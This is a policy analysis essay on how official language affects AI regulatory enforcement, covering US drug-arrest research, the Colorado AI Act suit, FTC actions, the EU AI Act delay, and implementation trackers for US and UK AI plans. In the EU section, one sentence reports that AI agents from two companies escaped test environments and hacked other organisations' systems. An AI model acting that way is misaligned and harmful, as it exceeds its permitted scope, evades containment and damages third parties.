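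The American political scientist Murray Edelman gave reasons to expect the opposite in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that much political language and many laws mainly reassure a worried public. Once people believe the government has dealt with a threat, they stop watching, and the organised interests that follow the details get most of what they want. On this view, a minister who promises to be tough on AI companies may make tough action less likely, because fewer voters will check what happens next.

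Research on crime policy gives Edelman some support. Marion and Oliver (2013) note in *Going Symbolic* that studies have consistently found American presidents relying on symbolic rhetoric about crime. But Edelman was mostly describing a public that can't see what agencies do. A prosecutor whose career depends on the president may treat the same rhetoric as practical guidance. A speech that reassures voters could also redirect officials, much as Matland's symbolic implementation can involve a lot of activity.

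If official language substitutes for action, enforcement should stay flat or fall after a promise to get tough, but if it guides officials, enforcement should move in the direction of the language.

### Presidents and drug arrests

The best measurements of this effect come from drug policy. Whitford and Yates studied presidential rhetoric in the war on drugs in *Policy Signals and Executive Governance* (2003) and extended the work in a book, *Presidential Rhetoric and the Public Agenda* (2009). They found that federal prosecutors brought more drug cases when presidents talked more about drugs. In the book, which also covers the Drug Enforcement Administration and local enforcement, they conclude that presidents can use speeches to drive policy if they choose their issues and statements carefully.

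*When the President Speaks…* objects that this research only assumes that presidents change public opinion about drugs. That matters less for enforcement, since prosecutors can respond to the president whether or not voters do. Reverse causation is a bigger worry. Presidents may talk about drugs because drug use is already rising, in which case speeches and prosecutions would increase together even if the speeches had no effect on prosecutors. *The Political Responsiveness of Violent Crime Prosecution*, which uses charging data from 1996 to 2011, also considers the signals prosecutors receive from Congress and the local public, which may change at the same time as the president's.

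In *Political Campaigning, and Racial Discrimination in Arrests for Drugs*, Barilari and Zambiasi (2023) tried to separate the effect of the president's words from other influences on arrests. They tracked monthly arrests by 1,383 police agencies in 40 states from 1984 to 1990. In September 1986 President Reagan called for a national crusade against drugs, and Congress passed the first of two harsh anti-drug laws. The laws should have had little direct effect on most possession arrests, because local police make those under state law.

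To find places where people heard more of the campaign, the researchers used counties where the two parties had been within 26 percentage points of each other in the 1984 presidential election, reasoning that politicians campaign hardest where the vote is close. Local newspaper coverage supported this. After 1986, mentions of "war on drugs", "crack cocaine" and "Willie Horton" (a Black prisoner whom the Republicans featured in their 1988 campaign) rose more in the competitive counties. The researchers then compared police agencies within the same state and year to control for differences between state laws.

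After September 1986, arrests of Black people for possessing cocaine or heroin rose about 6.6% more in the competitive counties than in the others. For white people the estimate was −1.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect on the racial gap is the difference between the two, 8 points. The standard error on the 6.6% is about 3.2 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 13%.

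To make reverse causation less plausible, Barilari and Zambiasi also measured how much the presidents talked about drugs each month, using software that sorted 11,171 presidential papers by topic. Arrests in one county are unlikely to change what a president tells the whole country. When the presidents talked more about drugs, arrests of Black people rose more in the competitive counties.

A third factor could still explain the result, such as crack cocaine spreading faster in competitive counties. The researchers adjusted for how common crack was, but only by state and only as of 1985. However, they found no significant effect on arrests for robbery, prostitution or murder, which a wave of crack use would probably have increased too. Funding is harder to rule out because the 1986 law also provided grants for local policing. If competitive counties received more of that money, some of the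 effect came from the grants rather than from speeches.

Reagan's rallies come closer to isolating the effect of the words. In cities where he held one after the 1986 law, the racial gap in arrests rose by about 50 percentage points during the month of the rally, with no significant difference in the months before or after. Neither the law nor the size of the police force is likely to have changed much in a month. But the direction of the result is more believable than its size. There were only 14 such rallies, and a presidential visit probably puts more police on the streets. Many agencies also made no arrests of this kind in a typical month, so a few extra ones could produce a large percentage.

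### How far this carries over to AI

A police officer can arrest someone for possession in an afternoon, while a case against an AI company may occupy several lawyers for a year. At most AI regulators, an effect of 6.6% would be undetectable. For an agency that brings ten cases a year, 6.6% is less than one case, and the yearly total will often vary by three in either direction if cases arise more or less at random.

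Other differences suggest that official language affects AI enforcement more than it affected drug policing. Thousands of local police officers had no direct link to the president, but a handful of senior officials decide most AI cases, and they usually know exactly what the government wants. Regulators can also answer a call to stop burdening innovation by not pursuing cases, which is easier than finding the investigators and evidence that a crackdown requires. The drug studies tested only the effect of calls for more enforcement.

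### From "red tape" to a lawsuit in Colorado

In America's AI Action Plan, the White House called for removing "bureaucratic red tape" at the federal and state levels, as CFO Dive noted. President Trump followed the plan in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which created a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge. The order also connected this review to federal grants, according to the Wilson Center.

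The attorney general set up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), takes most of its wording from the president's order. It repeats his complaint about "cumbersome regulation" and his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, then makes it the Task Force's "sole responsibility" to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. Because this is its only job, the Task Force has little besides lawsuits to show its superiors.

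The Task Force can't cancel a state law by itself. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must identify and refer a law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must block the law. Commerce was supposed to publish its list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March, but it still hadn't when the Justice Department went to court in April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

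The case concerned a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department asked to join the suit on 24 April. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the law breaches the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it would require companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but let them discriminate to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the administration's first use of litigation to limit states' power to regulate AI. Colorado's law was an unsurprising target because it was the only state law that Trump's order had singled out, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes.

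The Task Force's role in this is less clear. Jenner & Block noted that the department's press release doesn't mention it. The release quotes the heads of the Civil Rights Division and the Civil Division, but the January memo names only the Civil Division head as a Task Force member, although the attorney general can add others. The department might have joined the suit even without the Task Force.

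Colorado gave way before any judge ruled on the merits. Its attorney general promised not to enforce the law until the legislature finished revising it and officials wrote new rules, the National Law Review reported. The court then suspended the case's deadlines at all sides' request. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed a replacement on 14 May that focuses on transparency and is due to take effect in January 2027. The new law omits the diversity provision that the Justice Department had objected to. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that some or all of the lawsuit may now be moot.

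Federal pressure may have worked in Colorado mainly because the governor already agreed with it. He had been urging legislators to revise the law for two years, as Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports, and the old law was due to take effect on 30 June. Earlier attempts at reform had failed in two regular sessions and a special one, so the lawsuit may have supplied the final push. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

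### What the Federal Trade Commission did with its old orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law. In the AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that the FTC review all its final orders and try to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, the FTC dropped its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the FTC's first action to implement the plan.

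The FTC accused Rytr in 2024 of helping subscribers write fake customer reviews, and a settlement banned the company from offering any service that generates reviews. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* later concluded that there had been no case. The complaint did not allege that anyone had used the tool to post a false review, or that Rytr knew of one.

The commissioners treated the plan as more binding than it is, writing that it "requires" the review when it only recommends one. The FTC went further in its press release, describing the Rytr order as burdening innovation "in violation of" the plan, which is a set of recommendations rather than a law.

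Even so, the plan may not have changed the result. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had voted against the Rytr case in 2024, arguing that the same reasoning would condemn makers of pencils and printers. By December 2025 the old majority had gone, and the vote to drop the order was 2–0. The plan probably gave Ferguson an occasion to do what he already wanted. The FTC also promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to deceive people, so one dropped order is poor evidence of a general retreat. To judge whether the FTC was retreating, an assessor would need to know how many AI orders it had reviewed and decided to keep.

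Companies have to guess at future enforcement from the cases they can see. *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, interprets the decision as a sign that the FTC will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls an AI product unfair. A company that accepts this interpretation may release a product it would have held back a year earlier.

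By late July 2026 the FTC had also proposed a policy statement on state AI laws, warning that companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with such laws may be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The risk falls on developers who make such changes without clearly disclosing them, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected on behalf of EFF, a digital rights group, that the government can't make itself the arbiter of truth.

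A proposed statement is not legally binding, but a developer that adjusts its model to comply with a state law now has to worry about a federal case and may decide to adjust it less. If so, the FTC will have weakened the state law without opening an investigation, and a count of its cases will not capture this effect.

The proposal also shows that language about cutting red tape doesn't always reduce companies' legal risks. In *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*, Hendrix and Lennett (2026) quote the sociologist Alondra Nelson describing the administration's approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement".

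### "Simplification" in the European Union

European officials have preferred the word "simplification", and the main result for AI is the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so companies gained 16 months for some systems and a year for others.

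This is a strong effect, but it is a change in the law, so a regulator that doesn't enforce the high-risk duties in 2027 may just be following the new timetable. Lawmakers also used the amendment to ban AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of people, so "simplification" described only part of it.

Enforcement of the rest of the Act may be getting tougher. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

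The incidents seem to have influenced the Commission more than its own talk of simplification, which suggested it would leave the companies alone. Officials can want less paperwork for ordinary businesses and still react to a serious security failure. However, the reports describe plans rather than enforcement, and some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act.

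### Chinese local governments and central slogans

Local officials in China depend on their superiors for promotion, so they have good reason to respond visibly to the central government's priorities, and sometimes to overdo it. AI data centres are the best-known example. MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (2025) described more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024, and cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

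Slogans weren't the only cause. The property market had slumped, and local governments and investors were looking for something else to build. These are also cases of overinvestment, so they show that local officials may amplify a signal from the centre, but not that local regulators become stricter or more lenient with AI companies when the slogans change.

### The Anthropic rulings

American courts have disagreed about how far to accept the government's stated reasons for acting against Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

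Two designations under different laws led to two lawsuits. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

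A court deciding whether the government has retaliated has to ask why officials acted, and what they said at the time is some of the best evidence. Hostile remarks can therefore make a government lose a case it might otherwise win. When officials claim to be protecting national security, judges tend to ask whether the stated reason is good enough and look less hard for a hidden one. The Supreme Court did this in 2018, when it upheld President Trump's travel ban despite his earlier statements about Muslims.

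Officials' language may matter less in the Colorado case. In its press release, the Justice Department accuses the state of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", but the court would judge Colorado's law, not the department's motives. An assessor should check whether the speaker's motives are at issue in the case before treating a speech as a legal liability.

### Testing whether the words made a difference

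The fairest way to test whether official language shapes enforcement is to compare enforcement before and after the language changes, while the law and the staff stay the same. Few cases meet those conditions.

| Episode | Same law? | Same staff? | What else could explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan's rallies | Yes | Probably | Extra police for the visit; few arrests |
| The FTC's Rytr decision | Yes | No, the majority had changed | The chairman's existing views |
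| The Justice Department's Colorado suit | Yes | Mostly, apart from the new Task Force | xAI had just sued, and the state law was about to take effect |
| Delay of the EU's high-risk duties | No | Not relevant | The new timetable |

Even when neither the law nor the staff has changed, an assessor needs a comparison group, because enforcement can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a consumer agency opened 12 AI investigations and 40 others in the year before ministers began calling for lighter AI regulation. In the year after, it opened 6 AI investigations and 38 others. The other investigations fell by 5%. If AI investigations had fallen at the same rate, the agency would have opened about 11, roughly five more than it did.

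With numbers this small, five missing cases could be chance, so the assessor would want data from several years or agencies before drawing a conclusion. If complaints about AI also fell by half, companies may have started behaving better. The assessor should count investigations, charges and penalties instead of press releases, because an agency can change what it announces within a week, while a new case takes months.

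The most useful records are probably those of cases that never became public. If an agency's lawyers recommended 12 AI cases in each of two years, and its leaders approved all 12 in the first year but only six in the second, a lack of staff or evidence is unlikely to explain the drop. The assessor can then ask the leaders why they rejected the other six.

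## What counts of completed actions measure

Outsiders can usually see whether an agency has published a report or opened a website, but they rarely see which cases its leaders turned down. Journalists and researchers therefore often judge an AI plan by the share of its actions the government has completed. Researchers in the United States have calculated this share for three sets of federal AI policies since 2022, and the results depend heavily on the method.

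### How researchers build a tracker

An implementation tracker is a table with one row for each action the government is supposed to take and a column for whether it has done so. Researchers make one in four steps:

1. They divide the text into single actions and list them, with the responsible agency and any deadline.
2. They decide what evidence will count as proof, preferably before they look at any.
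3. They search public records, such as agency websites, official documents, testimony and news reports.
4. They give each action a status.

The most detailed tracker is Stanford HAI's, which lists 150 requirements from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and records whether each had a deadline, had none, or was a continuing duty. The researchers marked a requirement "implemented" only if they found enough public evidence besides the White House's own fact sheet. "In progress" meant that an agency had done part of the work, the extent of progress was unclear, or the work had to continue. They used "not verifiably implemented" when they couldn't find conclusive evidence.

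The tracker has separate columns for the status according to the White House, the responsible agency and outside evidence, so readers can compare them. For example, the order required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training and safety tests. The White House listed this as done in January 2024. Stanford HAI marked it "in progress", because the department hadn't disclosed which companies had to report and because collecting the information was an ongoing task. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the department had started using its powers but nobody outside could tell how well the system worked.

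### Stanford's 2022 study

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) had applied the method to an earlier set of policies: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Together they contained 45 requirements, and the researchers could verify that agencies had implemented fewer than 40% of them, or at most 17.

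They also searched across more than 200 federal agencies for plans identifying each agency's legal powers to regulate AI and inventories of the ways it used AI. Of the agencies they examined, 88% had failed to provide a plan, and roughly half or more had failed to file an inventory.

The researchers blamed a lack of leadership and capacity. The missing plans and inventories are good evidence that agencies had fallen short, because agencies were supposed to publish them. The 40% figure is weaker evidence, since an agency might have done some of the other work without announcing it.

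### The 2023 order at 90 and 180 days

By the end of January 2024, 90 days after Biden signed the order, 21 of its 150 requirements were due, and the White House reported that agencies had completed them all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 as fully implemented and eight as in progress, but found no conclusive evidence for the other two.

That gives a success rate of 100% by the White House's count, 90% if work in progress counts, and 52% if it doesn't. Stanford emphasised the 90% figure at the time, but Stanford HAI's later overview, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, gives 52%. The researchers had verified 15 of the White House's claims in full, including four that weren't yet due. That is 10% of all 150 requirements, but using it as the success rate would be unfair to the agencies because most of the deadlines hadn't arrived.

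At 180 days, Stanford HAI could confirm 49 (71%) of the 69 due requirements that the White House described as complete. The increase from 52% may mean that agencies were finishing more of their work, or only that they were publishing more evidence of it.

In October 2024 the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the order's first year, more than 100 in all. Stanford had last updated its tracker in June, so the tracker can't confirm that claim.

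### What the revocation did to completed work

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than three months after that announcement. The actions were still complete, so a count of them would not have changed, but some of the work lasted much better than the rest.

Many of the requirements were for reports. "The reports have been written and the recommendations generated," Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Anyone could still use the reports, but no agency had to follow their recommendations.

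The Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, likewise thought the repeal had little effect by itself, because agencies had essentially finished their tasks. It paid more attention to an order Trump issued three days later, which started a 180-day review of everything agencies had done under the old one. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), the president told his advisers to identify actions that conflicted with the new policy or might hinder it.

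The review covered a White House budget office memo, M-24-10, that told agencies how to adopt and manage AI. The administration rescinded the memo, but its April 2025 replacement still required agencies to have chief AI officers and publish compliance plans. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power and data, also survived. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to meet one of the order's requirements, with 10 federal agencies and 25 outside partners. By August 2026 it had resources from 13 agencies and 28 private contributors.

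These differences suggest that a plan should also be judged by its durability, meaning whether a completed action will still have an effect after the government that took it has left office. Assessors can ask who could undo the action and what would remain if they did. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, while repealing a law takes a vote in Congress. Closing a programme that hundreds of research teams rely on is legally easier than repealing a law, but the teams will object. A report may stay online for decades, but it isn't durable in this sense if it influences no one.

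An assessor can't see all of this on the day an agency finishes a task, so a tracker needs another column, filled in a year later and again after any change of government. Stanford stopped updating its tracker when Trump revoked the order, understandably, since agencies no longer had to meet the requirements. But that was also when the researchers could have started to find out which completed items would last.

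A lack of durability isn't always a fault. Voters may elect a new government because they dislike what the old one did, and an agency that carried out its orders properly hasn't failed just because a later president cancelled them. The assessor should therefore report durability separately from completion. America's AI Action Plan is also vulnerable to cancellation because it relies largely on executive action. The Wilson Center suggested that Congress could provide lasting legal authority and funding where executive action isn't enough.

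### The Wilson Center's audit of the Action Plan

The Wilson Center's audit gives the status of all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026, about 13 months after the White House published the plan.

| Status | Recommendations | Share of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

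This table can yield three arithmetically correct figures for the plan's progress. An opponent of the administration can claim that the plan is 7% complete. A supporter can add the first two rows and claim that 59% is complete or partly implemented. A bolder supporter could leave out the 33 unverifiable recommendations, because nobody knows their status, and get 87% (61 out of 70).

The true number of completed recommendations could be anywhere from seven, if agencies completed none of the unverifiable ones, to 40 (39%), if they completed them all. Anyone who quotes a single percentage should therefore publish the whole table with it.

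Even the seven completed items are administrative outputs. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of results, and the contrast is clear in several parts of the plan:

| Area | What agencies had produced | What the public record did not yet show |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | An AI literacy framework, an apprenticeship website and about $50 million in announced retraining grants | How many workers the grants had helped |
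| Buying AI | Purchasing tools and negotiated deals with AI companies | Better purchases across government |
| Permits | Coverage of two data centre projects by a federal process for speeding up permits | Shorter waits |
| Power grid | A funding offer of about $1.9 billion, and an order to six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users | New transmission capacity or faster connections |

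Some of these results could hardly have appeared in 13 months. Power lines take years to build, and at Savannah River the government had only just chosen a company to negotiate with. The Wilson Center attributed the lack of finished infrastructure mostly to how hard it has become to build in the United States, rather than to the administration. That is a fair defence of the administration's record so far, but a funding offer still doesn't count as a finished power line.

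### Exports

Many stages can separate an output from a result, as the American AI Exports Program shows. At the audit's cutoff, the Commerce Department had not yet named any of the packages companies had proposed. Two federal finance agencies had begun preparing to support exports, but the Wilson Center found no public commitment to finance a package.

On 16 November the department moved to the next stage and named the first 33 groups of companies, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). (The programme's name now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) Each group offers a full set of technology, from hardware to applications, and American officials will present the packages to foreign buyers as a menu. The groups also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

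A tracker could now record that the department has selected its packages, but a referral for financing isn't a loan. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) points out that, under the department's April notice, selection doesn't guarantee financing or any other benefit.

Even signed contracts with foreign customers might not show that the AI exports programme worked. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a Gulf state was already going to buy American chips, and the seller joined the programme to get its export licence sooner, the sale would count as a success even though the programme had only saved the seller time. To find the programme's effect, an assessor could look for buyers who had been close to choosing a Chinese supplier, or for deals that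 depended on a federal loan.

In November the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described an agreement to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar. Before crediting the agreement to the programme, an assessor would need to know whether it involves any of the 33 packages and how many of the chips have shipped.

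### Research computing

The record on research computing is better. NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states by the time of the audit. These figures count people who got help, so they are more informative than the number of agencies taking part, but they don't show how much computing each team received or whether it was enough.

It is also hard to know how much of this to credit to the Action Plan. Stanford had already marked the launch of NAIRR as implemented under Biden's order, and the Wilson Center counted the programme's reach as progress under Trump's plan. Both were right about what existed, but adding up the achievements of the two documents would count NAIRR twice. To measure what happened under the plan, an assessor would subtract the teams NAIRR supported before July 2025. If there were 400, for example, only about 200 would belong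 to the plan's first year, and some of those might have got help without the plan.

Start-ups that don't qualify for a research programme have gained little from NAIRR's growth, and they still lack the federal market for computing power that the Wilson Center looked for.

### Where the counts mislead

A count of completed actions gives every action the same weight. Suppose a plan has nine recommendations to publish guidance and one to connect new power stations to the grid. A government that publishes all the guidance but doesn't connect the power stations has completed 90% of the plan. If the assessor thinks the grid connection matters as much as 27 pieces of guidance, the figure falls to 25% (9 out of 36). Nobody could prove that 27 is the right number, so it's probably better to report the most important recommendations separately than to invent weights for all of them.

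Counting every action equally also gives officials a reason to finish the easy ones. If an agency can write three guidance documents in the time it takes to negotiate one grid connection, the documents will improve its score more. This incentive is stronger when a government assesses its own progress, as the British government did when it reported meeting 38 of the 50 actions in its AI plan.

Some evidence suggests that agencies can meet a requirement without changing much. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 94% of large American agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer by October 2024. But 89% of the 80 officers named across agencies of all sizes already had another main job, such as chief information officer. About 65% of agencies hadn't specifically asked Congress for AI funding for 2025, although Stanford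 HAI accepts that uncertainty about budgets may have contributed. Only nine of the 42 agencies that filed plans for complying with the budget office's memo detailed how they would implement safeguards on generative AI.

This doesn't prove that agencies did the minimum because somebody was counting. The rules allowed them to give the post to someone with another job, and a chief information officer may do it well. But a tracker that records only whether the post exists can't show whether it exists in name only.

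Counts can also miss work that is secret. Biden's order required agencies to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Publishing those assessments could help an attacker, and even a list of agencies that hadn't finished theirs might reveal which were unprepared. The Wilson Center couldn't find some of the biosecurity mechanisms that the plan had called for, but acknowledged that work might be going on out of public view. If assessors treat work they can't publicly verify as not done, they will be unfair to the agencies with the most sensitive jobs.

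Secrecy can't excuse every gap, however. Stanford couldn't verify, for example, the claim that the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI, and announcing that seems unlikely to have endangered anyone. For sensitive items, a congressional committee or an inspector general with the right security clearance could check the work and publish only whether the agency had finished it.

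Classifying actions also involves judgement, especially when progress is partial. The State Department ran a pilot that let some people renew visas without leaving the United States, which satisfied one requirement of the 2023 order. A related requirement was to keep enough visa appointments available for AI experts. Stanford HAI marked the visa work "in progress" because the pilot didn't fully meet that ongoing requirement, but another researcher might have marked the pilot as done.

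These decisions can change the headline figure. If a second coder moved ten of the Wilson Center's 54 partly implemented recommendations to "in progress", the share that was complete or partly implemented would fall from 59% to just under half. Two people could code each recommendation separately and publish how often they disagreed, to help readers judge whether a difference of a few percentage points is meaningful.

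### The case for counting anyway

Crude counts may still improve government. After Stanford's 2022 study, and with growing media attention, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates on their use of AI. The 2023 order then had clearer tasks, deadlines and reporting duties than the earlier ones. Only 12% of the agencies covered by the 2019 order had published the AI plans it required. Under the later memo, 30 of the 35 agencies (86%) in Stanford's main group published a compliance plan or a statement that they didn't use AI. Eight of the 30 were late, mostly by a few weeks.

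The two percentages cover different groups of agencies and different documents, so the comparison is rough. Stanford was also judging the influence of its own work. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the 2022 study came out, so Congress would probably have taken more interest in AI whatever the researchers found. Still, the study gave members of Congress a list of missing documents to ask about, which is more useful at a hearing than a general complaint.

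The improvement didn't carry over to the Action Plan, and its lack of deadlines makes outside counting more useful.

### What to count instead

The Wilson Center proposed that the next review look for results by checking whether retraining grants have reached workers, government purchases have improved, permits and grid connections take less time, federal sites have working infrastructure, and export applications have led to financed agreements. It also suggested that Congress require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations.

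Most of these measures need a starting figure and a comparison. To test the permit reforms, an assessor would need to know how long similar data centres waited before the plan, and how long projects outside the faster process wait now. If waiting times fell from 20 months to 14 for projects inside the process and from 20 to 17 for those outside it, the process might account for three months of the six-month drop. The process has covered only two data centres so far, too few for a reliable comparison. Companies may also enter their easiest projects, which would make the process look more effective than it is.

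For retraining, the Labor Department could ask people six months after a course whether they have jobs that use the training, and compare them with similar workers who didn't get a place. That would cost more than counting certificates, so it makes sense to start with the largest grants.

Assessors should keep counting outputs while they wait for results like these. If the Labor Department isn't paying out its retraining grants, a simple tracker can show this within months, long before a study of workers' jobs could. But once the department has paid the grants, assessors should replace "grants paid" with a measure of what happened to the workers, rather than mark the recommendation complete.

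## The criteria applied to the United Kingdom's AI plan

A government can finish most of the actions in its AI plan and still lack something it needs to get results, such as electricity for a data centre. The seven criteria below are meant to help identify what is missing. They cover the plan's wording, the agreements it depends on, the agencies that carry it out, its funding, how officials enforce rules, the results, and what survives a change of government.

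| Criterion | Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable commitments | Could an outsider tell if the government failed to do this? | Text that names an agency, an action, a date, a budget and proof of completion |
| Agreements still needed | Who can still stop it, and who can change their mind? | Permits, grid offers, leases, signed customer contracts |
| Agency capacity | Has the agency done something similar, and what is it shortest of? | Past results, filled posts, legal powers |
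| Money spent | How much has reached the people who will use it? | Payments, divided by a named budget figure |
| Enforcement consistent with stated aims | Do officials treat companies as the plan said they would? | Investigations, penalties and dropped cases, with a comparison group |
| Outcomes | What changed that would not have changed anyway? | A starting figure, a later figure and a comparison |
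| Durability | What would remain if a new government lost interest? | Laws, long contracts, regular users |

### Why an average misleads

Suppose a data centre needs land, planning permission, finance, chips, a customer and electricity. An assessor gives the project nine out of ten for each of the first five and zero for electricity, because nobody can connect the site to the grid. The average is 7.5, a high score for a data centre that can't operate. Better land could raise the average to 7.7, but the data centre still couldn't operate without electricity.

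An average works better when a strong element can make up for a weak one. If ten colleges teach the same AI course and one teaches it badly, the other nine still produce trained workers.

Multiplying the marks would correctly give the data centre a zero, but it would also exaggerate small differences between marks that nobody can set precisely. Seven marks of 0.8 multiply to 0.21 and seven marks of 0.9 to 0.48, so a slightly more generous assessor would more than double the result.

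The published assessment should be a profile that gives a verdict on each criterion and identifies the plan's weakest point, which is the shortage that would limit results most if nobody fixed it. The weakest point isn't always the criterion with the worst verdict. A programme that the next government could easily cancel has poor durability, but that may not matter for years, while a missing grid connection matters now. Good outcomes should also outweigh bad forecasts, so an agency that looked understaffed hardly matters once its data centre is running.

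Assessors cannot rank countries from these profiles, and two assessors may disagree about the weakest point. But they would be disagreeing about things they can investigate, such as grid connections and engineers, rather than about how to weight the criteria.

### What "38 of 50" counts

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), in January 2026, a year after the plan itself. The department reported success on 38 of Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations.

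The update doesn't define success. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, wrote in her foreword that the government had "met 38 of the 50 actions", but the introduction contains a weaker claim, that it had "met our commitments against" 38 actions. This is weaker because Clifford wrote the recommendations, while the government chose what to commit to in response. If the government answered a recommendation for more computing by promising a roadmap, it could keep that promise before installing any computers.

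The government also assessed its own progress. It published a dashboard, built by the prime minister's data science team, that shows progress on each action, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. But outsiders can at least use the dashboard to challenge individual entries.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded the 76% total "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus", but noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. DSIT acknowledged that it still had to bring the plan's data centre zones "from designation to delivery".

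### Public computing

Public computing is probably the plan's best result. In July 2025 the government launched Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an infographic, AI computing capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025. (One exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations per second.)

The plan deserves only part of the credit for the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which the previous government announced in 2023, because buying and building such a machine takes more than six months. But the new government completed it, and researchers are using public computing for projects such as a Cambridge model that simulates materials atom by atom.

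In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response of January 2025, ministers promised to expand computing capacity "by at least 20x by 2030". The published target is 420 exaFLOPs, 20 times the 2025 figure, and reaching it requires capacity to double about every 14 months for five years. Ministers could have set an easier target of 40 exaFLOPs by measuring from the 2 exaFLOPs of 2024, and they would have been halfway there within a year.

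This commitment does well on the first criterion because it has a number and a date. It also needs relatively few outside agreements, since the government is buying the machines itself rather than persuading a company to invest. The next check is the supercomputer centre at Cambridge, where the government promised to increase capacity sixfold by spring 2026.

Funding is harder to judge because the progress update doesn't give the amount paid so far. The government committed £2 billion to the expansion, or about £5 million for each exaFLOP it still has to add. Most of the new capacity has to arrive after 2026, so the weakest point is that later budgets may not keep up.

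### AI Growth Zones

AI Growth Zones are places where the government offers data centre developers help with planning and energy. By January 2026 it had designated five, in Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, North East England and Lanarkshire in Scotland. DSIT credited them with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and creating more than 15,000 jobs.

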